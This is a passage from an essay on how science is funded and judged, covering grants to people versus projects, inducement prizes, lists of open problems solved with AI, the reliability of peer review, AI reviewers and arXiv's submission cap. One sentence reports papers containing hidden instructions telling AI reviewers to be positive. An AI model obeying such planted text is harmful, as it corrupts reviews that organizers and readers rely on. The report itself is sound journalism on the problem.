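MIRA does provide stability. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reports a 2021 renewal rate of 86%, against 45% for R01s. The comparison favors MIRA because the first established scientists to hold MIRAs had unusually large grants beforehand, but the gap was also wide among scientists renewing their first early-career grants, at 72% to 33%. Renewal rates don't measure how good the research was, though, and NIGMS expects higher rates for MIRA partly because it is committed to the program.

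The evidence on output is thinner. Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, summarizes a first comparison of MIRA holders with similar R01 holders. Established MIRA holders published more papers a year and applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH. Early-career scientists from the first rounds also published more, but those from later rounds did not, perhaps because they had less time. MIRAs were also larger, which could explain part of the difference. The median new award to an established scientist was about $260,000 a year in the later rounds, against about $217,000 for an R01. NIGMS planned to publish a fuller report on its results in 2026.

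Canada's health research agency ran a similar experiment, putting about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget into seven-year Foundation Grants. It ended the grants because they went unevenly to men and women, research areas and institutions. Nintil found no analysis of whether they had produced better science.

More recently, the US National Science Foundation began funding teams through a program called X-Labs, which will start with scientific instruments. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes the program as building on HHMI's model and cites Azoulay's study in support. But that study followed individual biologists who chose their own problems, so it gives little reason to expect the same gain from teams that build instruments.

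### Time, freedom and career stage

One NIH program, at the National Cancer Institute, gives some early-career scientists two years of funding beyond the usual five but keeps the grant's aims. *From improvised to intentional* credits this with a rise of nearly 40% in the share who later won a second R01. Extra time may therefore help even without more freedom, although a second grant is only a proxy for good research.

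Studies of research novelty disagree about which scientists benefit from which kind of funding. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews several of them. Early-career winners of European Research Council grants took more risks than unsuccessful applicants did, but senior winners did not. In Japan, high-status scientists did more novel work on competitive project grants than on internal funding that institutions give out without a competition, while low-status scientists did less. A plausible reason is that a well-known scientist can win a grant for a strange idea, while an unknown one has to propose something safe. If so, open-ended funding would most help the scientists HHMI is least likely to choose.

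Funders can also support scientists indefinitely. The NIH employs some scientists directly, and their salaries do not depend on winning grants. According to *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, the NIH's outside grants yield more papers and citations per dollar, while its in-house research has more influence on later clinical work, a measure closer to the agency's purpose. The two groups of scientists also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of indefinite support. But it suggests that counting papers, as most of the evaluations above do, could favour project grants.

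### Choosing between them

Awards to people suit goals that a funder can describe only by naming a field. Azoulay and Li argue that an investment in people may last longer than one in a particular project, because promising lines of research shift. A funder with a mission still needs to set limits on the field. MIRA holders can follow any new idea within NIGMS's mission, much as Kelly let his physicists choose their own problems within semiconductors.

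Project grants suit work when the funder can state the steps and result in advance, especially if changing course is expensive. NIGMS excludes clinical trials of safety and effectiveness from MIRA, along with clinical research that recruits patients at several sites. It says the fixed commitments of multi-site research do not fit such a flexible award. Project grants also allow scientists with no track record to be judged on their ideas, although panels may be wary of unusual ones.

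Funders could also back many projects and drop most of them early, as ARPA-E's directors sometimes do. In a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, this works better than making a few long commitments if the funder wants breakthroughs. But the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. Scientists who expect a funder to stop slow projects will not propose them, and the funder will not know which projects it missed.

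For established scientists with strong records, the evidence for person awards comes mainly from the HHMI study, and the true effect is probably well below the 96% it estimated. For early-career scientists, the European and MIRA results are encouraging, and a modest award that comes up for renewal after five years limits the money lost on a bad choice. None of these programs randomly assigned scientists to person awards or project grants, which Azoulay and Li want funders to try. An agency with more good applicants than it can fund could do this cheaply by drawing lots.

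## When can a vague goal be turned into a prize or a list of problems?

A funder that makes grants has to judge the work before it happens, whether it funds people or projects. With an inducement prize, the funder announces a reward for whoever first meets a stated target, then judges only the result. The funder needs a target it can write down in advance, a test of whether somebody has met it, and solvers who can pay for their own work until they win. "Cure cancer" fails the first requirement, but ARPA-E's cost target for storing electricity would have met it. A funder with a vague goal has to find a precise target to stand in for it, as DARPA's managers do.

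### Grant or prize

*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) models the choice between paying for the work and paying for success. Suppose success is worth 20 to the funder. Careful work raises the scientist's chance of success from 10% to 40%, but she would need at least 3 to make up for the extra effort. The funder can't see whether she is careful, so a grant gives her no incentive to be, because she receives it either way. With a prize of 20, being careful raises her expected winnings by 6 (0.3 × 20), so she makes the effort. Her expected winnings are then 8 (0.4 × 20), which leaves 5 after subtracting 3 for her effort, so the funder can charge her an entry fee of up to 5.

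Now suppose the funder can see everything a scientist does but cannot tell how likely her project is to succeed. The work costs 4. Half of all projects have an 80% chance of success and the other half 40%. A prize must be 10 to make the weaker projects worth attempting (0.4 × 10 = 4), but scientists with stronger projects then expect 8. The funder pays 6 per project on average, although a grant of 4 would have paid for the same work. A prize of 5 would attract only the stronger projects, which is better if the weaker ones aren't worth funding.

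In most research, the funder can't see how much effort scientists make or how good their projects are. Rietzke and Chen find that the funder should then always offer a prize for the strongest projects but may do better to give weaker ones only a grant. A grant still encourages some effort if it pays for equipment that makes effort more productive. They also recommend that grant holders pay part of the cost, so that people with weak projects have less reason to exaggerate their quality. The share of projects that should be offered a prize depends on how strongly scientists respond to larger rewards. In one of their examples, the best 75% of projects should be offered one if a 10% larger reward raises effort by 0.9%, but only the best 30% if it raises effort by 0.3%.

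American government contracts fit this pattern. According to a study cited by Rietzke and Chen, agencies used fixed prices for at least 95% of housekeeping and construction contracts between 2000 and 2014, but for only 57% of space research contracts. Rietzke and Chen admit that contractors' dislike of risk could also explain the difference. Their model, like Manso's, assumes that the funder can recognize success.

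### What counted as finding the longitude

In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east–west position. This was more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025). Parliament knew of several methods that were "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice", in the words of the Act's opening (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Board of Longitude Explorers*). One was to carry an accurate clock. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a sailor who knows the time at home can compare it with local noon and calculate his longitude.

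The Longitude Act required a method to be "Practicable and Useful at Sea" and to work on a single voyage to the West Indies, which turned out to be different conditions. To win the full reward, the method had to be accurate to half a degree, which for a clock means an error of no more than two minutes. In 1764 the clockmaker John Harrison's watch reached Barbados with an error of 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

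Everyone agreed that Harrison's watch had passed the test. But *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017) explains that the Board of Longitude, which judged the reward, feared that nobody else could make one like it. The Board paid half the money once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and would pay the rest only if he showed that others could make such watches. He appealed to Parliament and the king, and got most of the remainder in 1773. Parliament then rewrote the criteria for the reward.

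Harrison has the better claim under the voyage test, but the word "practicable" favors the Board. Siegel, in *Law and Longitude*, considers how a court might have ruled and thinks the popular account is unfair to the Board. The Board's fears also proved sound, because Harrison's design never went into regular production and the marine chronometers that sailors came to use worked quite differently.

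The reward did not work purely as a prize either. The Board first met in 1737, and *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022) says it had spent the previous 23 years rejecting over a hundred poor proposals one by one. The Board then gave Harrison £500, five times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary, to build a second clock, and by 1760 his grants had reached £4,000. The article concludes that these grants mattered more than the £20,000 prize. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017), a study of the inventors of marine chronometers, gives the prize more credit. It argues that the prize drew key inventors into the field, while the progress payments funded their research. Both accounts agree that Harrison could not have paid for the work alone.

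### A million dollars for better guesses

Netflix set a much clearer target in 2006, when it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. On a scale of one to five stars, the error had to fall from 0.9525 to 0.8572. The company wanted better recommendations and chose rating error as a proxy because it was easy to measure (Amatriain and Basilico, *Netflix Recommendations*, 2012).

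Netflix scored entries on two sets of ratings, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. A public leaderboard showed teams their scores on one set, but the second set, which decided the winner, stayed secret so that nobody could tune a system to it. Two teams tied after three years, and Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reports that the winner had submitted its entry 24 minutes before the other.

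Netflix never used the winning system. It used a blend of two algorithms from a team that had won an interim prize after the first year. The blend had an error of 0.88, about three-quarters of the way to the target. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes the company's explanation that the further gains "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then Netflix's customers were also moving from DVDs to streaming. When Netflix sent discs by post, a star rating was its main evidence that somebody had watched a film, but with streaming it could see what people watched.

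Nobody cheated, and the winner did what Netflix had asked, but the target had become less useful by the end of the contest. Netflix's chief executive still thought the company had got much more than its money's worth, which is plausible, since two years of extra work by the leading teams cost it almost nothing.

### Paying by the dose

A funder can also pay for a product's use, which makes it harder to meet the target without serving the purpose behind it. In 2007, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. The Living Library describes this "advance market commitment" as a subsidy on each dose instead of one large payment.

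The donors specified how much of the disease in poor countries a vaccine had to prevent and left the World Health Organization to check its safety and quality. A manufacturer that qualified received $7 a dose at first, half of it from the donors' fund, and in return had to keep supplying the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund could subsidize about 430 million doses. Countries had to ask for the vaccine and pay a small part of the price, so a vaccine that met the specification but that no country wanted would have earned nothing from the fund. Under similar terms, Harrison would have earned little from a watch that no other maker could copy.

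Manufacturers have supplied the vaccine to millions of children. But companies were already developing it for rich countries when the donors made their promise, so the program is a better test of whether such a commitment gets a vaccine produced and delivered than of whether it gets one invented. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lists criticisms that the program did not speed up research, was expensive, and had supply shortages and weak competition among manufacturers.

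### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England wanted better farm machinery, a much vaguer goal than Netflix's. Each year it turned part of that goal into specific prizes, announced a year ahead. In 1856, for example, it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that would be "an economical substitute for the plough or the spade". Its engineers tried the machines on working farms and measured the force needed to pull each plough.

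The judges could withhold prizes on the list and reward inventions that nobody had thought to ask for. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and awarded it a year later to an improved machine. The Society announced 205 silver medals and awarded 498.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. Each extra medal raised the number of entries for that kind of machine by about 12%, while doubling the prize money raised it by about 7%. On average, the money covered a third of the price of a single winning machine. Inventors seem to have wanted the Society's approval mostly as advertising.

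More entries don't necessarily mean more invention, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. They found no reliable effect of prizes on patents over the whole century. The best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule and so could not favour fields where inventors were already busy. In those years, an extra medal increased patents in the relevant field by about 8%, while doubling the prize money increased them by less than 1%. They found no sign that inventors had switched from other fields.

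This is unusually good evidence for a prize, but it covers only 17 years, and some inventors may have delayed patents to coincide with a show. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from another British society between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging because it finds that inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes.

### Who pays for the losers

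The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for clean cars that exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and could be manufactured commercially. Fiona Murray and her colleagues followed the competition from the inside. In MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), she reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, paid for mostly by team members, their friends and their families. Together the teams spent far more than the purse, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants said in surveys that winning was not an important motive, and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun.

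Most of the teams duplicated each other's work, which an economist might call waste. Murray argues that duplication is tolerable when nobody knows what the solution will look like. It costs the funder little, but the expense to the teams limits who can enter. Brunt and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for a $10 million spaceflight prize. A team with an average chance of winning could expect to recover about a tenth of what it spent. A scientist who needs an expensive laboratory and has no other reason to compete would be foolish to enter.

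Murray also found that the organizers had to change the rules midway, splitting the competition into two divisions and adding two races. She thinks such changes are almost inevitable, and that sponsors underestimate the cost of running a prize. Challenge Works (2026), which designs prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence on whether prizes cause innovation is still emerging, partly because every prize is different.

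### Lists of problems

Mathematicians can run something like a prize without a sponsor, because their problems are easy to write down, other mathematicians can check a proof, and a solver needs little besides time. David Hilbert published 23 open problems after a lecture in Paris in 1900. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems and promised small sums for solutions to some of them.

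The money seems to matter little. Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, turned down the prize money. A list works mainly by showing people which questions others will care about. The career concerns that Holmstrom modelled then motivate researchers well, because any future employer can recognize a solution to a famous problem, even one that took ten years. Other sciences can sometimes copy this. Since 1994, a competition held every two years has asked researchers to predict the shapes of proteins. Works in Progress credits it with dramatic improvements, although the winners get little more than prestige.

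A list can only include problems that its author already knows how to describe. In his sixth problem, Hilbert asked for an axiomatic treatment of physics, and nobody can say what would finish it. In his tenth, he asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The proof required an exact definition of a procedure, which Alan Turing and others supplied in the 1930s. Their work, which wasn't on Hilbert's list, founded the theory of computing.

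### Handing the list to machines

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that half of famous conjectures were still open after about 100 years. At that rate, a list of 100 would lose about two problems every three years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In November 2026 mathematicians got a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which was on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's.

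A count like this is better evidence than a series of announcements because it includes the unsolved problems. When OpenAI announced an earlier result, a commenter at Understanding AI guessed that its models had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures they had tried.

Listed problems suit AI for the same reason they suit prizes, which is that the principal does not have to watch the work or judge the worker. Software such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line and reject a faulty one. AI also does more than find easy counterexamples. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports an expert's view that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems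 computers can solve even approximately, uses a completely new construction. So AI can produce new ideas while working on a listed problem, though in these cases people had chosen the problem.

People still have to decide which problems matter. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems for testing AI. According to the group's *FrontierMath*, the mathematicians who contribute problems rate how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting within a subfield to a major breakthrough.

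They also have to state the problem correctly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, and AI systems have solved some of the easier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao concludes that once there is a good, maintained database of precise problems, people and machines can work through it systematically. But Erdős wrote some of his problems carelessly. As first listed, problem 728 asked for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b not too small, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by a certain margin. (Here a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a.) Setting a equal to n answers this at once, because both products become n! × b!.

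Contributors to the site concluded that Erdős and his co-authors must have meant a and b to be smaller than n, and in January 2026 AI systems proved that harder version. A proof checker would have accepted the trivial answer too, because it checks a proof only against the statement as written.

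## How reliably can reviewers judge research?

Most research can't be tested the way software can check a proof or a sea voyage could test Harrison's watch, so funders, journals and conferences ask other scientists what it is worth. Reviewers may disagree, so that the outcome depends on who read the proposal or paper, or they may agree and still be wrong about which research will prove valuable. Agreement is easier to study than accuracy because it requires only a second set of reviewers, while the value of research may take decades to become clear.

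### Reviewing the same work twice

*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes a study, published in 1981, in which Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon had 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation reviewed a second time. The proposals came from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and half of them had been funded. The researchers sent them to new reviewers through the National Academy of Sciences, then ranked the proposals within each field by the original scores and again by the new ones. A quarter of the proposals moved between the top and bottom halves. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

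Whether disagreeing on a quarter of proposals is a lot depends on how often reviewers would disagree if they chose at random. If two committees each accept a share *a* of proposals independently at random, the chance that only the first accepts a given proposal is *a*(1 − *a*). The chance that only the second does is the same, so they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the proposals. If each accepts half, they disagree on 50%, so the foundation's reviewers disagreed half as often as chance would predict. If each accepts 5%, they disagree on only 9.5%, so committees that accept few proposals can agree on most of them by chance.

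The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice run a test in which they sent about a tenth of the submitted papers, picked at random, to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the 2014 test, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the 2021 test.

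| Test | Items reviewed twice | Share accepted | Disagreement expected by chance | Disagreement observed | Reduction compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 1981 | 150 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 25% | 37.5% | 25.9% | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 22.7% | 35.1% | 23.0% | 35% |

The observed disagreement is about a quarter in every row, but the conference committees did much worse relative to chance than the foundation's reviewers. The 2021 figure is slightly too high because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as cases of agreement. Without them, the reduction relative to chance is 31%, the same as in 2014. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two tests, but this does not seem to have made the conference's decisions more arbitrary.

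When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted but accepted only 14.9% of the papers the other rejected. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar gap for grant applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. These gaps don't by themselves show that reviewers recognize bad work more easily than good work, because two committees that each reject three-quarters of papers would agree on most rejections even if they chose at random. Random committees at NeurIPS would have disagreed about 77.3% of accepted papers and 22.7% of rejected ones. The real committees' disagreement rates were about a third lower on both.

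Choosing only the best papers is harder. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have put about one on both. Prestigious awards that go to a few percent of applicants may also involve a good deal of luck.

Careless reviewing does not explain all of this, because scientists who disagree about what makes a paper good will score it differently however carefully they read it. For 24 papers in 2021, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. When the organizers asked authors to rank their own papers, co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. After adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half the variation in scores comes from opinions that a paper's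 other reviewers do not share.

### A result of zero

In a study published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues imitated the NIH's grant review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers' scores for the same application. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how bad a score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

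Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still disagreed. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05. An official who watched only one panel would have seen its members converge on a score without learning that another panel was converging on a different one.

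The main weakness of the study is its choice of applications. All 25 had won NIH funding, so they came from roughly the top 18%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. They use a measure called reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. In a simple model:

reliability = variation in quality ÷ (variation in quality + reviewer noise ÷ number of reviewers)

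Measured reliability falls when a study includes only the best applications, even if the reviewers are just as good. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, reviewer noise has a variance of 2, and each application has three reviewers. Reliability across all applications is then 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Among the best fifth, the variance in quality is only about 0.22, so reliability falls to 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 2/3) = 0.25. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 in a sample of 2,076 NIH applications that covered the full range of quality. They also found that estimates of zero are quite likely among top applications even when reviewers agree to some extent.

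This makes Pier's result much less worrying, but a funder that can pay for only the best fifth or tenth of applications has to choose among the ones that reviewers struggle to tell apart.

Other studies fall between these extremes. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, half of which the NIH had at first rejected and then funded after revision. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Their data included both successful and unsuccessful applications, so their results are a better guide to how review works in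 practice.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that only 3.1% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were always harsh or always generous. Most of it depended on the particular application and reviewer. Training reviewers or adjusting their scores is therefore unlikely to help much. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to help a little.

In Forscher's study, reviewers agreed more about the applicant (0.29) than about the proposal as a whole. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge applicants by counting their papers and past grants, which different people will do in much the same way whether or not the count is a good measure of the applicant. A funder that supports people instead of projects may therefore get judgements that are more consistent but no more accurate.

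### Do scores predict what research achieves?

Disagreement among reviewers also limits how well their scores can predict a later result. In standard measurement theory, the correlation between a score and that result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The maximum is 0.45 when reliability is 0.2 and 0.77 when it is 0.6. Scores reach the maximum only if the average opinion of many reviewers would predict the result perfectly.

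In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study of how well peer review scores predict research results, and Science in the Classroom reprints it as *Does peer review choose the best science?* They tracked the publications, citations and patents from more than 130,000 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores did better on every measure, even among applicants with similar records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents.

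*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%. Within that group, scores hardly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. *Research Funding*, published the same year, uses the reanalysis to argue that NIH reviewers cannot prioritize applications well enough to justify the way the agency distributes money.

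Both studies include only grants that the NIH funded, because a rejected application produces no grant to track. They therefore cannot show how well reviewers weed out bad proposals, which may be the most useful thing reviewers do. Leaving out low scores also weakens the correlation between scores and results. If that correlation were 0.3 across all applications, and both scores and results followed a bell curve, it would be only about 0.15 among the best-scoring fifth. Li and Agha's result therefore probably understates how well reviewers judge the full range of applications. Fang and colleagues' result is more relevant to a funder choosing among strong applications.

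The two results are also closer than they seem. Nintil quotes Li and Agha's figures for citations per grant, which averaged 291 with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations. That adds up to a real gain over thousands of grants, but it is tiny compared with the usual variation between grants, so the scores would be little help in choosing between two particular applications.

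Researchers can compare rejected NeurIPS papers with accepted ones, because authors usually publish their rejected papers elsewhere. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for 414 accepted papers and for 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers. They conclude that reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. That may be true, but the rejected papers also covered a wider range of quality, which would raise the correlation by itself. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

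Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their scores did (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence guess that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts readers. If so, citations partly measure clarity. Citations also don't show whether a result replicates.

In an evidence review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, Guthrie and colleagues call peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". That seems fair for applications near the funding line.

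### Reviewers and new ideas

Adding reviewers reduces noise, because one reviewer's odd opinion matters less in an average of twelve, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all twelve share. For a funder with an ill-defined goal, the most worrying shared bias would be one against unfamiliar ideas.

In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and assigned reviewers to proposals at random, producing 2,130 pairings. Funders normally send unusual proposals to unusual reviewers, which makes it hard to tell whether the proposal or the reviewer explains the score. Random assignment avoids this problem. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, the opposite of what favouritism towards their own subject would predict. Boudreau and colleagues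 think experts notice more faults in work they know well, and that people find new ideas hard to evaluate.

The experiment measured reviewers' scores, not the results of the research, so it cannot show that the novel proposals deserved better scores. Many new ideas are bad, and a reviewer who marks them all down will often be right. But a funder looking for rare breakthroughs loses more from missing one than from funding several failed projects. Average scores do not reflect that, which is one reason to let program managers overrule them, as ARPA-E does.

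Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to be inconsistent. If every committee dislikes a certain kind of paper, its author will fail everywhere, but if committees' tastes vary, the author can try again and eventually find a sympathetic one. They point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Harnad argued in 1985 that disagreement among scientists is informative and even essential, and that Cole and his coauthors had made the disagreement sound like a lottery.

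### What review does besides ranking

Defenders of review can accept that reviewers rank strong proposals badly, because their best-supported argument is that review keeps out the worst work. The reliability that Erosheva and colleagues found across the full range of applications supports this argument, as does the weak correlation between scores and citations among rejected NeurIPS papers.

Another plausible reason is that reviewers' comments improve the work, and many scientists can name a mistake that a reviewer caught in a paper. But successful resubmissions are poor evidence for this, because some would succeed by chance. If a panel funded 20% of applications at random, a scientist who submitted the same proposal twice would have a 36% chance of winning at least once. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a Cochrane review, a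 systematic survey of medical evidence, which found "little empirical evidence" on the effects of reviewing grant applications.

Review may also make scientists more careful before they submit, even if reviewers are not very accurate. If careful checking raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 15% to 30%, it may be worth the author's time, even though the committee will still reject most careful papers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts that noisy measures can motivate effort. The effect of review on care is hard to test because the careless papers that scientists decide not to submit leave no record.

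### Drawing lots near the line

If reviewers can recognize bad proposals but cannot rank good ones, a funder could ask them only to reject the bad ones. *Research Funding* proposes a modified lottery, in which reviewers reject unsound applications and the funder picks at random from the rest. Some funders also let reviewers choose a few exceptional applications to fund outside the lottery.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of 126 applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants, but only 40% thought so for other kinds. Supporters of lotteries had hoped they would save applicants effort, but most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The British Academy began using a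 lottery to choose among acceptable applications for its small grants in 2022, and has since reported a wider mix of applicants and winners.

These results show who applies, who wins and how they feel about it, but not whether the research is any better. Lotteries could eventually answer that, because a fair draw chooses winners at random, so a funder could learn what its money had achieved by following both winners and losers.

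A lottery also removes the incentive for a scientist who is sure to pass the quality test to keep improving the proposal. This saves effort that would have gone into polishing sentences, but it can also discourage scientists from thinking harder about the experiment.

### AI reviewers

Conferences have started using AI to make up for a shortage of careful reviewers. In 2025 the organizers of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran a randomized trial with more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system read each selected review and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer, for example where a criticism was too vague to act on. Thakkar and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions changed their reviews, and that people who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the changed ones more informative. The trial did not test whether decisions became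 more accurate, which would be a higher bar.

For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an unscored AI-written review to the human reviews in the first round. Some reviewers elsewhere have used AI without waiting for permission. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers in which authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive.

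A single AI model can read thousands of papers and apply the same standard to each, which would raise agreement. But it would also repeat the same mistakes, so twelve reviews from one model are much less useful than twelve from people with different views. If the model gave low scores to a certain kind of paper, the author would have no sympathetic committee to turn to, which is the danger Cortes and Lawrence described.

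### When papers outgrow their checkers

AI also helps scientists write papers faster, and people still do most of the checking. Scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before any journal has reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators turn away work that is not proper research, but they do not review papers in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 to 20,569 in the eight years to September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

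arXiv had already tried narrower rules. In 2025 it began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, a rule that The Decoder describes as using outside review as a quality gate. This passes the work on to journals and conferences that are short of reviewers themselves. In May 2026, according to Economist Writing Every Day, a moderator announced penalties for all the authors of a paper with clear signs that nobody had checked its AI-written text, such as references to papers that do not exist.

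On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month in all subjects. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. She explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who went far beyond it.

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who used an AI model to help draft her criticism, objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. She is right that the limit doesn't depend on quality, since it stops a productive scientist's third good paper and lets through two bad ones from somebody else. But moderators can count submissions far faster than they can judge them, and judging had become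 too slow.

arXiv's limit on submissions per author did not reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Most scientists never wrote more than two papers a month, and a group of five can still submit ten between them.

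## What happens when scientists are rewarded by a measure?

arXiv counted papers because it could not judge them fast enough. Universities and governments often count papers for the same reason, and some attach money and jobs to the result. The standard warning is Goodhart's law, which takes its name from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of papers a scientist publishes may be a fair proxy for what she has found out, until her salary depends on it.

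A proxy can fail because people shift their effort towards it, like the scientist in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model who wrote papers instead of checking them. It can also fail because people cheat. It can even fail when everybody is honest and nobody responds to the incentive. If universities hire whoever publishes most, the jobs go to scientists whose methods happen to produce many papers. Those scientists then train the next generation in the same methods, good or bad.

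### Bad methods without bad intentions

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a computer model of this process. In it, 100 laboratories compete and none of them ever cheats. Each has a level of effort between 1 and 100, which stands for everything that makes research rigorous, such as collecting more data. Effort reduces false positives, which are false hypotheses that a study seems to confirm. It also slows a laboratory down:

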